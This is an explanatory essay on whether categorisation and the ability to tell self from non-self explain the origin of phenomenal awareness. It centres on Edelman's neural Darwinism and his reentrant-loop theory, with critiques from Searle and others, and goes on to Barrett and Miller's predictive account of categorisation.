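# Whether categorisation and the self-other distinction explain the origin of awareness

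## What does it mean to say that categorising and a sense of self explain awareness?

Awareness is the fact that some states feel like something to the creature that has them, as when a toothache hurts or a lemon tastes sour. Several theories in neuroscience, psychology and philosophy trace its origin to categorisation (sorting things into kinds) and the ability to separate what belongs to oneself from what doesn't. Neither capacity has an obvious connection with feeling. The biologist Gerald Edelman put both at the centre of a theory of consciousness, and later theorists have developed versions based on prediction, learning, movement and social life. How much any of these accounts explains depends on what the theorist means by "awareness", "self" and "origin", since writers use each word in more than one way.

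### A hand on the arm

Someone lying in the dark feels a hand settle on her forearm. She knows at once, without looking, whether it is her own.

Part of the reason is that people experience their own touch as weaker than somebody else's, even at the same intensity. Enmalm, Vagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability and Agency Shape Self-Touch Perception*, trace the usual explanation to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physiologist. When the brain sends a command to move the hand, it keeps a copy and uses it to predict what the skin is about to feel. If the touch arrives as predicted, the brain turns the sensation down. The brain has no such prediction for somebody else's touch, so it doesn't weaken that sensation in the same way.

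Not every difference between the two touches works this way. Enmalm and colleagues sat thirty women in pairs, with a curtain between them, and had them compare their own skin with their partner's. When the women stroked a forearm with their fingertips, they judged their partner's softer than their own. When they stroked a palm with their forearm, their own skin seemed softer. The researchers suspect that the double sensation of self-touch is responsible, since a woman who strokes her own forearm also feels the rougher skin of her hand against it.

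The word "consciousness" covers several things in this scene. The touch feels like something to the woman in the dark. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and "awareness" will mean this from here on. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) distinguishes it from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. The woman has access consciousness because she can pull her arm away and say that somebody is in the room.

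Self-consciousness, by contrast, is awareness of oneself *as* oneself. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates it with Oedipus, who knew that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate. Oedipus was the slayer, so he knew something about himself, but he didn't know that *he himself* would meet that fate. The woman in the dark might feel the touch keenly without thinking about herself at all.

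Confusing phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness can lead to faulty inferences, as in the case of blindsight. People with this condition guess correctly about objects in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing, but they can't use the information to guide their actions. Some researchers concluded that the function of phenomenal consciousness is to make information available for action. Block objected that the patients lack both phenomenal and access consciousness in the blind field, so the case can't show that the phenomenal kind serves this function. A theory built on categorising risks the same mistake, because sorting things into kinds makes information usable, which explains access, but a further step is needed to explain feeling.

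Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) don't accept Block's division. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, they treat the two notions as conditions that every conscious state must meet. The state's content must have a format that could feel like something, and other systems in the brain must have access to that content. Phillips replies, in *In defense of a distinction*, that this settles by definition whether experience can occur without access, which Block wants to settle with evidence. If access were part of what "awareness" means, any theory of how information becomes usable would automatically explain part of awareness. Even Mudrik and colleagues grant that access to information doesn't logically entail experience.

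### What counts as categorising

*Categorization is 'baked' into the brain* (Barrett and Miller, 2026) defines a category as a group of things similar enough to be treated as equivalent for some purpose. Categorising means treating them that way. The definition doesn't mention words, concepts or deliberate thought.

*To Cognize is to Categorize* (Harnad, 2005) gives a similar account based on behaviour. A system categorises when it has adapted to give the same response to the same *kind* of input. Sand shifts differently when the wind blows from different directions, but it isn't categorising, because an identical push on identical sand always has the same result. A pigeon categorises once it has learned, for food, to peck one key when it sees a black circle and another when it sees a white one. Harnad also counts evolution as a form of adapting, so the categories that animals have from birth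 are included.

His main example is colour. Two shades on either side of the boundary between blue and green look further apart than two shades of blue, even when the physical difference is the same size. Here the category affects how the shades look. But a theory can explain why an experience has the character it has without explaining why there is any experience, and the colour example bears only on the character.

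Barrett and Miller argue, from anatomy, recordings of single neurons and brain imaging, that the brain starts categorising a signal in the earliest stage of processing. In the older view, the brain detects features and assembles them before categorising the result by matching it against memory. If Barrett and Miller are right, categorising is close to everything the brain does with its input. It would then be easy to find wherever there is awareness, but hard to use to explain what sets awareness apart.

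### Four ways of telling self from non-self

"The self/non-self distinction" sounds like one ability. The research covers at least four.

Telling one's own movement from outside change is the most basic of them. The image on an animal's retina slides both when the animal turns its head and when the world moves. Physiologists call input the animal causes reafference, and input with an outside cause exafference. *Looking for the Self*, a paper on drug-induced loss of the sense of self, reports Christoff and colleagues' proposal that the feedback loops separating the two already specify a self, because they give the organism a perspective from which it perceives and acts.

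An animal can also tell its own body from other objects. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter hides a participant's hand, puts a rubber hand in view and strokes both in sync, and participants report feeling the touch on the rubber hand. Some patients with brain damage make the opposite mistake and insist that a paralysed limb isn't theirs. Oka and Isoda (2026), in *Brain mechanisms underlying self-other distinction for bodily self-recognition*, suggest that the brain keeps updating its estimate of how likely a body is to be its own, using the body's appearance, the angle of view, and whether sight and touch change in step with movement. Woźniak (2018), in *"I" and "Me"*, treats belonging to the self as a matter of degree, and mentions transplant patients who, after successful surgery, perceive the new organ as a foreign object inside them.

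A third problem is telling one's own imagery from perception. Someone wondering whether a couch will fit through a door can picture it turning. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain that such imagery could be mistaken for perception because the brain uses the same machinery for both. A separate system for imagining would take a lot of resources, since it would need its own copy of everything the brain has learned about how objects behave. With shared machinery, the brain has to work out whether the activity comes from the world. Imagery usually has less sensory detail than perception and is more deliberately controlled. Neither clue is decisive, since some images come to mind involuntarily and people also direct their attention at real things. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain must weigh the clues flexibly.

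Here, "self-other distinction" means only the social case, which is separating one's own mind from other minds. It includes knowing that a friend holds a belief one doesn't share, or that one's sudden gloom came from the person across the table.

Researchers often conflate these abilities. *The Transdiagnostic Relevance of Self-Other Distinction to Psychiatry* defines self-other distinction to include both physical and mental states, and *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* describes distinguishing imagination from perception as intrinsically tied to recognising one's own actions and thoughts. The abilities may well be linked. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) point out in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* that intention could serve as a clue in both cases.

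But the self-other distinction may not be a single ability. *Comparing self–other distinction across motor, cognitive and affective domains* (Pronizius, Bukowski and Lamm, 2024) reports three tests of it in 243 people. In the first, participants lifted a finger on cue while a pictured hand lifted the same finger or a different one. In the second, they counted the discs visible to themselves or to a figure in a room. In the third, they rated how pleasant a sound was, for themselves or for a supposed partner who was hearing something else. Scores on the three tests didn't correlate. The tests may not be sensitive enough to detect a shared process, and one analysis did place the finger and disc tasks closer to each other than to the sound task. Still, showing that an animal discounts its own movements doesn't show that it has any of the other abilities.

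Many recent theories involve prediction, which has already come up in the case of touch. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly guesses what signals are about to arrive, compares each guess with what comes in, and uses the mismatch to improve the next guess. Categorising fits this account because predicting something means treating it as another case of something met before. The self fits too, because the results of one's own actions are among the easiest things to predict.

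### How strong is the claim?

The claim that categorising and a sense of self explain awareness can mean four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

| Reading | Claim | What would support it | What would tell against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accompaniment | Creatures with the two capacities tend to be aware | Signs of awareness rise and fall with the capacities across species, ages and states such as sleep | The two vary independently |
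| Necessity | Nothing is aware without them | Awareness goes whenever either capacity goes | One clear case of awareness without them |
| Sufficiency | Anything that has them is aware | Whatever gains them also shows independent signs of awareness | One clear case of the capacities without awareness |
| Constitution | Having them is what being aware consists in | Every difference in experience matches a difference in sorting or self-marking, with nothing left over | A failure of necessity or sufficiency, or signs that the capacities only cause awareness |

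The first question is whether categorising is necessary for awareness. When researchers flash barely visible images and ask people to build their own scale for what they experienced, the scale regularly includes a level called a "glimpse". *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* describes this as seeing something without knowing what it was, which is awareness without recognition of the object. A defender can answer that the brain had still categorised at some earlier stage, of the sort that Barrett and Miller describe. But if categorising happens at every stage, something else has to separate the conscious stages from the rest.

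Whether awareness requires a self depends partly on how awareness is defined. Schlicht notes that Block ascribes "me-ishness" to every phenomenal state. If me-ishness is part of what "awareness" means, a self is necessary by definition, and no experiment could test whether it is. Woźniak avoids this problem by separating the "Me", the contents of experience that a person experiences as their own, from the "I", the subject that has the experience. Research on body ownership is about the "Me". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Woźniak cites, holds that experience can occur without this quality of mineness, a claim that evidence could disprove.

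The claim that categorising and a self/non-self distinction are sufficient for awareness looks weak unless the theorist says which kind of distinction is meant. Schaefer (2022) writes in *Perceiving Ourselves and Others* that the first living systems seem to have used touch and taste to distinguish themselves from their surroundings, long before elaborate forms of consciousness. Marchetti (2024) notes in *The self and conscious experience* that some biologists describe the immune system as a self, and that defining the self as an organ of prediction would give selves to robots. Anyone who doubts that immune cells feel anything must therefore hold that awareness requires more than sorting things and having a self/non-self boundary.

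Correlation alone can't establish constitution. Brain research on consciousness typically looks for the smallest set of neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a particular experience. These are usually called "neural correlates", and *The No-Report Paradigm* notes that the name leaves open whether they cause the experience or are identical with it. Miller (2007), in *On the correlation/constitution distinction problem*, regards distinguishing correlation from constitution as a hard scientific problem in its own right. The self might even depend on experience, since Marchetti argues that the self as people know it is built out of conscious experience. If so, that self can't be the origin of experience.

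A more modest position is that researchers should look for the parts of a mechanism that make a difference to consciousness. Mckilliam (2024) defends this position in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency* and argues that the prefrontal cortex can be one of those parts without being strictly necessary. A sense of self could likewise make a difference to awareness without being strictly necessary for it.

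The constitutive reading concerns what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem, which is that even a complete account of what the brain does when someone feels a touch seems to leave open why they feel anything at all.

### Three kinds of origin

The "origin" of awareness may be an event in evolution, a stage in a child's development, or the moment a particular state becomes conscious. The timescales range from hundreds of millions of years to fractions of a second. One leading theory, the global neuronal workspace, holds that a content becomes conscious when brain areas share it widely. It predicts brief bursts of activity, or "ignitions", in frontal and parietal cortex. Mudrik and colleagues report that experiments have found these bursts mostly when a stimulus appears, and less when it disappears.

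An answer for one timescale may not hold for another. Perhaps an infant has to separate self from world before it can be aware of anything, but an adult can later have experiences without that separation. The developmental claim would then be true even though the claim about moments was false.

The date also depends on which kind of self is meant. *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception* notes that self-touch begins in the womb, which gives a fetus a chance to link its movements with what it feels. Children typically don't recognise themselves in a mirror until they are 18 to 24 months old. A theorist who ties awareness to mirror recognition must either deny that one-year-olds are aware or explain the awareness they have before they can recognise themselves.

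### Whether the capacity is human

Some versions of the thesis speak of a *human* capacity, which narrows the claim. According to Barrett and Miller, all animals categorise. Chimpanzees also pass the mirror test. After an experimenter marks an anaesthetised chimpanzee's face, the animal wakes, looks in the mirror and rubs the spot. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science leaves open whether passing means that an animal is aware of itself as a subject, or only that it can match a reflection to its body.

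If categorising and telling self from non-self are enough for awareness, a great many animals are aware, possibly including some very simple ones. A theorist who finds that unacceptable has to name something that only humans have and show that awareness, not just self-consciousness or the ability to talk about experience, depends on it. One candidate appears in *The evolution and development of the uniquely human capacity for emotional awareness* (Smith, Steklis and colleagues, 2020). Despite the words "uniquely human" in its title, the paper sets out to explain an *expanded* capacity in humans relative to other animals. This implies that other animals already have some of that capacity, so an account like this could succeed completely without explaining how awareness first arose.

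## How could sorting the world against the body's needs produce awareness?

Gerald Edelman looked for the origin of awareness in animals that have no language. He proposed that an animal is aware when its memory of what has been good or bad for its body interacts with what it is perceiving now. That memory combines the animal's categorisation of the world, which Edelman called "non-self", with the state of its own body, which he called "self".

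Edelman studied immunology before he studied the brain. Biologists had thought that the body makes an antibody by moulding it around an invading microbe. Edelman helped to show that the body already has millions of different antibodies, and that an invader causes whichever ones happen to fit it to multiply. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for his work on antibodies. In a 1993 essay in The New York Review of Books, the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes how Edelman then asked whether brains also work by selecting from a variety they already contain.

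### Categories without a teacher

*Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993) treats the world's lack of labels as the first problem a theory of the brain has to deal with. Nothing in the light reaching a newborn animal's eye marks where a stone ends and a toad begins. Yet pigeons that have seen a few photographs of fish can pick out fish they have never seen. Brains also vary far more than an engineer would tolerate in a machine, and even identical twins differ in their fine wiring at birth. Edelman thought this variation made categorising possible.

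In his theory, selection works on the brain twice. It acts on "neuronal groups", which are clusters of hundreds or thousands of closely connected nerve cells. During development, nerve cells migrate, connect and die in ways that the genes only loosely constrain, which produces many different circuits. Experience then strengthens some connections and weakens others, so that groups whose activity led to useful behaviour are more likely to respond next time.

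The groups also have to work together. The brain contains many maps, which are sheets of neurons laid out to match a sensory surface such as the skin or the retina. The visual cortex alone has more than thirty, some specialised for colour and others for movement or outline. Maps constantly signal to each other in both directions along many parallel fibres, a process Edelman calls reentry. If one map responds to a toad's outline while another responds to its hop, the active connections between them get stronger, which links the two responses without needing a master map to combine them.

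Edelman insisted that reentry differs from feedback. A thermostat, which works by feedback, compares the temperature with a setting and corrects the error along a fixed path, whereas reentry has no setting and no preferred direction. He compared reentry to a string quartet whose players are joined by thousands of wires, so that each keeps adjusting to the others without a conductor.

Selection also needs a standard of success. Edelman called such standards "values", meaning inherited biases towards things like warmth, food and light. A value strengthens whichever connections were active just before a good result. It doesn't specify the categories, so an infant that values food still has to learn what is edible.

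### What the automata could do

To test whether these ingredients could produce categories, Edelman's group built them into a series of automata. One of these, Darwin III, was a computer simulation with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm that sensed touch at its tip. One of its values, "seeing is better than not seeing", was a rule that strengthened recently active connections whenever something strongly stimulated the centre of the retina. Nobody programmed it to follow objects, but after watching shapes drift past at random, it followed them with its eye and reached for them. The researchers then gave it 55 objects, with eight trials for each. It separated striped, bumpy objects from the rest, responding by flailing its arm.

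Darwin III's successor, Darwin IV, controlled a real metre-high robot with wheels, a camera and an electrically conductive snout. It learned to collect coloured blocks and sort them by how much light they reflected. When the researchers cut the value circuits, the sorting stopped. Without its values, Darwin III never settled into consistent behaviour.

These experiments show that selection, reentry and values can produce simple categorising without a programmer supplying the categories. They give no evidence about awareness, and Edelman didn't expect them to. He meant perceptual categorisation to be nonconscious, as the philosopher John Searle emphasised in a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books. Darwin III had categories and inherited preferences, but Edelman's theory gives no reason to think it was aware of anything. Edelman therefore rejected the simplest version of the sufficiency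 claim. He could accept Barrett and Miller's view that the brain categorises from the earliest stage of perception, because he put the origin of awareness at a later step.

### The extra loop

Edelman set out that step in a compact notation in *The Remembered Present* (1989). Fehlinger's *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness* (2000) reproduces the notation with long extracts. "C" stands for categorisation, and the asterisk means that two categorisations interact, not multiplication.

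| Symbol | What it stands for | Where Edelman places it |
|---|---|---|
| C(W) | Categorising signals from the world, and from the animal's muscles, joints and voluntary movements ("non-self") | Thalamus and cortex |
| C(I) | Categorising signals from the body's interior, such as hormones and the nerves of the gut ("self") | Brain stem and limbic system, which are older in evolution |
| C(W)\*C(I) | Comparing the two | Hippocampus, septum and cingulate cortex |
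| C[C(W)\*C(I)] | Categorising the results of that comparison, which the cortex stores as "value-category memory" | Cingulate, temporal, parietal and frontal cortex |

Suppose a young fox finds an orange fungus under a log, eats it and soon gets sick. While it eats, C(W) groups together the fungus's colour, smell and shape. When the sickness comes, C(I) categorises the disturbance in the fox's gut and hormones. Neither process connects the fungus with the sickness. The hippocampus and nearby structures link the two in the order they happened, and the cortex stores the pairing as a separate concept, roughly "this sort of thing, then that sort of bodily trouble".

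A month later the fox comes across another orange fungus, beside a stream, while a magpie calls overhead. C(W) categorises all of this. The fox feels fine, so nothing in C(I) would make it avoid the fungus. But reentrant fibres carry signals back and forth between its value-category memory and the areas that are now categorising the colour and smell. The fungus becomes the thing to avoid in a scene that also includes the stream and the magpie, and the fox backs away. The new encounter alters the memory only afterwards.

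Edelman thought that primary consciousness, meaning awareness of things in the present, comes from the interaction between the memory and the present C(W). He called the connections that carry this interaction the "key reentrant loop", and the result the "remembered present". In his account the cycle takes a couple of hundred milliseconds. The stream, the magpie and the fungus are not causally connected, but the loop puts them in a single scene. It weights them by this fox's own history, so a fox that had eaten the fungus safely would have a different scene.

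A much simpler mechanism, such as a direct connection between the smell and a retreat, could keep the fox away from the fungus. The loop adds the ability to assess a complicated situation all at once in light of past experience. That would be useful, and in Block's terms it explains access consciousness. Edelman needed a further argument to show that the scene feels like anything to the fox.

The "self" in this notation doesn't match any of the four distinctions described earlier. C(I) covers the body's internal chemistry and upkeep, while signals from the animal's own moving legs fall under W, on the "non-self" side. In an interview for Web of Stories, however, Edelman described bodily signals like those from moving limbs as the foundation of the self. When a fetus kicks, he said, its muscles and joints send the brain different signals from those it gets when the mother presses on her belly.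 An animal could easily have both capacities, but evidence that a fetus registers its own kicks wouldn't show that it compares the world with the state of its gut, as the 1989 theory requires.

Edelman was fairly sure that chimpanzees have primary consciousness and thought it likely in most mammals and some birds. He ruled out lobsters, which have no cortex or equivalent structure. He was doubtful about snakes and suggested, half in jest, that whether they are conscious might depend on the temperature, since a cold-blooded animal's chemistry may be too unstable for the memory to work. By this account, awareness is about 300 million years old. The exclusions depend on his stated assumption that evolution could have used only the circuit he proposed.

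### What language adds

Edelman compared an animal with only primary consciousness to someone who sees a room by the beam of a torch. Such an animal can act on what happened last month, but it can't think about last month or plan for next month. That takes higher-order consciousness, which includes being aware of being aware. To explain it, Edelman proposed a second loop, connecting a memory for symbols with the brain areas that form concepts. Social life and language build up that memory, which lets an animal have concepts of itself, the past and the future. In the interview, Edelman remarked that calling an adult a fool insults them, whereas pressing on a fetus doesn't insult it. Apes have some capacity for higher-order consciousness without full language.

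Edelman didn't make awareness depend on higher-order consciousness, which includes what the previous section called self-consciousness. But in his 1992 book *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire*, as quoted on the blog Informing Thoughts, he wrote that *if* animals with only primary consciousness have qualia, they can't report them even to themselves, because they have no concept of self. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, and if primary consciousness might occur without them, the key loop doesn't by itself produce awareness in the sense used here. Elsewhere Edelman described primary consciousness as having mental images, and Searle took him to mean ordinary sensations. In a 2004 review of Edelman's *Wider than the Sky*, the philosopher Wesley Cooper still found the point unclear and asked whether qualia belonged only to higher-order consciousness.

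### Damasio's owner and Rosenfield's patients

Like Edelman, the neurologist Antonio Damasio bases awareness on the regulation of the body. But he describes the self as an owner that the brain adds to a mind that is already working, whereas Edelman describes it as one of two inputs that the brain compares.

Searle's 2011 review in The New York Review of Books sets out the argument of Damasio's *Self Comes to Mind*. The brain maps the body and the world, and these maps make up a mind that is not yet conscious. Structures below the cortex also map the most stable features of the body from moment to moment. These maps form the protoself, whose first products are "primordial feelings". When the fox smells the fungus, the smell changes the protoself, and the brain forms images of the fungus causing that change. Damasio calls this sequence the core self. He holds that the images become conscious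 because they now belong to someone. An autobiographical self, made largely of memories, comes later.

Searle objected that the account is circular. If the self is unconscious, Damasio hasn't explained why adding it to an unconscious mind should produce consciousness. If it already has feelings, he has assumed what he set out to explain. The term "primordial feelings" suggests that the self already has feelings, and so does a passage in which Damasio describes qualia as part of the protoself's own grounding. Searle suspected that consciousness produces the sense of self, rather than the reverse. He also pointed out that Damasio makes wakefulness a requirement and then has to treat dreams as an exception.

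*The Inflated Self* uses an experiment by Rafi Malach to argue against Damasio. Some participants judged their own emotional reactions to pictures, while others sorted the same pictures as fast as they could. During the sorting, the brain circuits involved in examining one's own reactions were inhibited, and participants rated their self-awareness as low. This is evidence against the view that vivid experience requires self-reflection, but it is much less of a problem for Damasio's protoself, because the brain keeps regulating the body however absorbed a person is in a task.

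Edelman's version can avoid the circularity because he defined C(I) by the nerves and hormones involved, without mentioning feeling. Sacks obscured this when he wrote that animals experience values as feelings. If they do, feeling exists before the loop, so the loop can't be its origin. But the theory doesn't need Sacks's addition, since a value in Darwin III was just a rule for changing the strength of connections.

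Israel Rosenfield, a physician and historian, made a stronger claim about categorising itself. Clancey (1993), in *The Biology of Consciousness*, reports his view that people can't categorise things without at the same time maintaining a relation between self and non-self. Rosenfield argued from neurological cases, many of them old ones that he reinterpreted:

- A patient called Mr. March could move his left hand only when someone told him to, and didn't treat it as his own.
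- Sacks, after an injury that left one leg paralysed and without feeling, found a strange leg in his bed and threw it out, landing on the floor along with it.
- Monsieur A, a patient of the nineteenth-century neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot, lost the ability to picture things or to recognise shapes, colours and his own family. He also reported feeling less sorrow.
- Mr. Baud had spent thirteen years in a hospital in La Rochelle. He said that he had once visited the town and never gone back, and that he had seen his mistress "last Saturday". He remembered nothing specific beyond the past twenty seconds.

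The cases make it plausible that a person's sense of their body and their past affects what they recognise, but they don't establish that categorising depends on that sense. Sacks could see that the object in his bed was a leg, so he had the right category and had lost only the sense that the leg was his. Clancey also mentions patients who can't recognise their friends and relatives but whose skin still shows an electrical response to them, which suggests that the brain goes on sorting faces even when the patient doesn't know whose they are. Monsieur A fits Rosenfield's claim better, because his recognition and his emotional life declined together, though a single injury could have damaged both. All four patients were aware throughout, so the cases are better evidence about what people are aware of, and how coherent that awareness is, than about why they are aware at all.

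### What the brain evidence supports

Reentry, Edelman's central mechanism, has had some experimental support. In recordings from the visual cortex of cats, neurons fired in rhythm about forty times a second while a bar moved across the animal's view. Two separate objects produced two independent patterns. Cells in opposite hemispheres could also fire in synchrony, and cutting the fibres between the hemispheres abolished that synchrony. Edelman took the results as direct evidence of reentry. When his group disrupted the reentrant connections in their computer models, the coordinated activity disappeared there too.

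By 2013, when Edelman and Gally published *Reentry*, the evidence included brain scans in which the activity of distant but related areas rises and falls together, and electrical recordings of large-scale synchrony. They also cite binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the experience switches between them although neither picture changes. They suggest that reentry may be critical for turning sensory activity into a stable percept that a person can report. That would connect reentry with experience, but so far the evidence for the connection is mainly correlational.

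Some of their evidence shows that reentry isn't enough. Under the anaesthetic propofol, reentrant signalling between thalamus and cortex produces highly synchronous slow brain waves, yet the patient is unconscious. In *A Universe of Consciousness* (2000), Edelman and Giulio Tononi observed something similar in epileptic seizures, when most neurons in the cortex fire fast and almost in unison as consciousness disappears. They concluded that consciousness requires brain activity that is coordinated but also varied and constantly changing. Adding this requirement is reasonable, but it means that the original ingredients could all be present and active in someone who feels nothing.

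The anatomy is also less certain than the theory requires. Standard scans show bundles of fibres but can't show which way the signals travel. Tracing studies have found that most of the bundles examined run in both directions, though Edelman and Gally acknowledge that few such studies exist. People born without the main connection between the hemispheres, one of the largest reentrant pathways, are nearly normal. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* (2017) describes reentry as so abstract that researchers have struggled to connect it with experimental results. That seems too harsh given the cat recordings, and Edelman and Gally define reentry concretely enough to look for, as two populations of excitatory neurons that each stimulate the other at the same time.

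The bigger gap is that this evidence concerns reentry in general, while Edelman's theory of awareness is about one particular loop, between a memory that pairs categories with bodily value and the areas that categorise the present scene. A good test would interrupt that loop while leaving the rest of perception working. Sacks thought blindsight was such a case, because he believed that categorising survives in it and only the final loop fails. His interpretation fits the theory, but he offered it after the fact, and the patients' injuries were to the visual cortex, which does much more than support this loop.

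### Does the loop explain awareness?

Edelman wanted more than neural correlates of consciousness, according to Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who worked with him. Seth's obituary, *Darwin's neuroscientist* (2014), describes him as trying to match features of experience with features of brain activity that would account for them. This approach has had some success. Reentry would explain why we experience a scene as a whole, since it joins scattered maps without a central controller. Value-category memory would explain why things look threatening or inviting depending on a creature's past.

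Searle praised the theory as the most thorough he had seen in neurobiology but thought it failed to explain consciousness. Every component is supposed to be nonconscious and to work through its structure and function. A brain could apparently have all of them, including reentry, and not be conscious. So consciousness can't consist of these components, and if they cause it, Edelman needed to explain how.

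The best known of Edelman's replies, from a 2003 paper quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Edelman (2003) quotes* (2009), is that "a theory to account for a hurricane is not a hurricane". No description of wine tasting can give the reader the taste of the wine, and one must be an individual to have that individual's experience. Fehlinger records the same idea as the maxim that being comes first and describing second.

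This is true, and it answers anyone who expects a theory of seeing red to give them the experience. But Searle was asking for an explanation of why the brain's processes produce experience at all. Meteorologists can show why warm water, moist air and a rotating planet produce violent winds, and after that nobody wonders why the storm is windy. Edelman's theory doesn't yet explain the taste of wine in this way. A reader can follow every step from C(W) to the loop and still wonder why the fox feels anything.

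He also argued that science deals in generalities, while no two people have the same qualia. Searle answered that fingerprints also differ from person to person, yet biologists can still explain skin. Edelman's third reply, quoted in Closer To Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry*, was that qualia are the fine discriminations that the brain's activity makes possible. This comes closest to linking categorising with feeling. On this view, to taste sourness is to distinguish it from everything else one might have been tasting. But Darwin III also discriminated, so Edelman needed to explain why only some kinds of discrimination are felt. He could point to the number and complexity of the felt ones, which explains why human experience is rich, but it is less clear that this explains why there is any experience at all.

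*Where does Awareness Dawn?*, a review of Searle's book on consciousness, defends Edelman by accusing Searle of confusing an explanation with an ultimate explanation. The defence has some merit. Scientific explanations usually leave something unexplained, and Edelman's can be a good account of how perception acquires personal meaning even if it doesn't explain feeling. But it is incomplete as an account of where awareness comes from, because feeling is what such an account has to explain. Later theories haven't explained it either. *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia* (2025) finds that theorists, including those who rely on reentry, rarely specify how activity in neural tissue would lead to an experience.

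### Could evolution have selected something that does nothing?

Edelman wanted awareness to be a product of natural selection, which acts on a trait through its effects. Sacks reported in 1993 that Edelman regarded primary consciousness as "efficacious" because it helps an animal adapt to a complicated environment. Ten years later, Edelman distinguished the reentrant activity of the thalamus and cortex, which he called C′, from the experience that goes with it, which he called C. In this later account, C′ causes both the animal's behaviour, such as a fox backing away, and the next round of C′, while C has no effects.

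He denied that this made C pointless. C states, he wrote, are "informational even if not causal". They are the discriminations that C′ makes possible, and people talk to one another about C states such as pains and colours, although C′ produces the talking. In *Wider than the Sky* he added that it is "safe", though false, to believe that one's experiences are causes. Because C reliably accompanies C′, someone who explains a wince by the pain will rarely go wrong. A 2011 paper by Edelman, Gally and Bernard Baars goes further and calls the belief a response to a "causal illusion", according to Conscious Entities' *a unified theory of consciousness* (2011).

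On this view, awareness is like the thump of a heartbeat. Selection favoured hearts that pump, and the thump came with the pumping. Edelman can therefore explain why evolved animals are aware without giving awareness a function of its own, provided that C′ does entail C. The analogy is imperfect because a thump has effects, such as a doctor hearing it, while C is supposed to have none.

The explanation then depends on what "entails" means, and Cooper pointed out that it can mean two things. If C follows from C′ by logic, neither can occur without the other, but Edelman never supplied the derivation. If the connection is just a law of nature, C′ without C is conceivable, and the theory describes a regularity without explaining it. Conscious Entities illustrates another way out with waves on the sea, which are nothing over and above the moving water. If experience is likewise nothing over and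 above C′, it does whatever C′ does, so selection could have favoured it. Edelman would then have to give up the claim that experience causes nothing. He moved towards this view when he wrote that qualia *are* discriminations, but according to Cooper he rejected outright identity and preferred to call qualia properties of the system.

*Qualities, subjectivity and spatial extension* (2026) argues that anyone looking for the function of consciousness should tie it to the basic properties of experience, or risk describing the function of something nonconscious. Edelman accepted that outcome in his 2003 account, where all the benefits he claimed for the loop, such as weighing up a scene and learning from it, belong to C′.

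The same difficulty affects the test that Edelman, Gally and Baars proposed in 2011. They proposed building a conscious machine on their principles, and suggested that one sign of success would be mentally rotating an image. A machine that could do this would be good evidence that its builders had reproduced C′. But if C causes nothing, the machine would rotate the image equally well without it, so only someone who already accepted that C′ entails C could conclude that the machine was aware.

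## If the brain categorises by predicting, does a predicted self make it aware?

Edelman argued that the brain first categorises nonconsciously, and that awareness arises when this categorising later connects with bodily memory. Barrett and Miller reverse the order, arguing that the brain first prepares the body for what is likely to happen, and that these preparations shape how it categorises sensory input.

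### Categories that begin with the body

A woman out for a walk meets a small furry animal with whiskers. In the older view, her visual cortex first detects lines and edges. Later areas combine these into paws, ears and a nose, and then into a whole animal. Her brain compares the result with a prototype, a sort of ideal cat held in memory, and labels it "cat". It plans an action, such as bending down to stroke the animal, only after applying the label.

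Barrett and Miller base their alternative on a gradient in the cortex. The areas at one end are the first to receive signals from the eyes, ears and skin. They contain many small neurons with few connections, which preserve detail. The neurons at the other end, the "limbic edge", are fewer, larger and much better connected, and they link directly to the deep structures that regulate the heart, gut and hormones. As signals travel towards the limbic edge, the brain compresses them into a summary that drops detail and keeps what they have in common. Two different sights with the same summary belong, for the moment, to the same category. The summary may be something like "threat" or "reward", and it also serves as a rough plan of action.

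Predictions travel the other way. The limbic areas build a summary from past experience and send it along two routes. On the way down to the brainstem and spinal cord, it expands into detailed commands to particular organs and muscles. Copies of the commands go to the sensory areas, where they expand into detailed predictions of what the walker will see, hear and feel. These predictions are in place before signals arrive from the senses. They suppress matching signals, while mismatches travel back towards the limbic edge, where they can change the next prediction. For Barrett and Miller, categorising a signal is this interaction between prediction and input.

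The system exists to manage the body's energy. Barrett and Miller use the term "allostasis" for anticipating the body's needs and preparing to meet them. Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* illustrates the effect on categories with a bruised apple, which is food to someone exhausted and hungry but a poor piece of fruit to someone who has just eaten. Similarly, a scratch on the leg means little on a familiar path, but the brain may categorise it as a snake in tall grass in a strange place, when the heart is already beating faster. In this account, a category is something the brain does on a particular occasion, and the cat that makes a good pet belongs to a different category from the cat that makes a good mouser.

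### How strong is the evidence?

Much of the evidence is anatomical. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, about 90 per cent of the synapses carry feedback from other parts of the cortex. Even the relay station between the eye and the cortex receives more signals from the cortex than from the retina. Neurons in the primary visual cortex also change their responses with context, which counts against the idea that each one detects a fixed feature. They can keep firing after retinal damage cuts off their normal input, apparently driven by the anterior cingulate, a limbic region that helps control the internal organs.

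Electrical recordings are consistent with this. Fast "gamma" rhythms, above thirty cycles a second, are strongest in the upper layers of the cortex, where mismatch signals start. Slower rhythms, of roughly twelve to thirty cycles a second, are strongest in the deep layers that send out feedback. Barrett and Miller cite the hypothesis that the slower rhythms work like a stencil, inhibiting activity everywhere except where the current task requires it.

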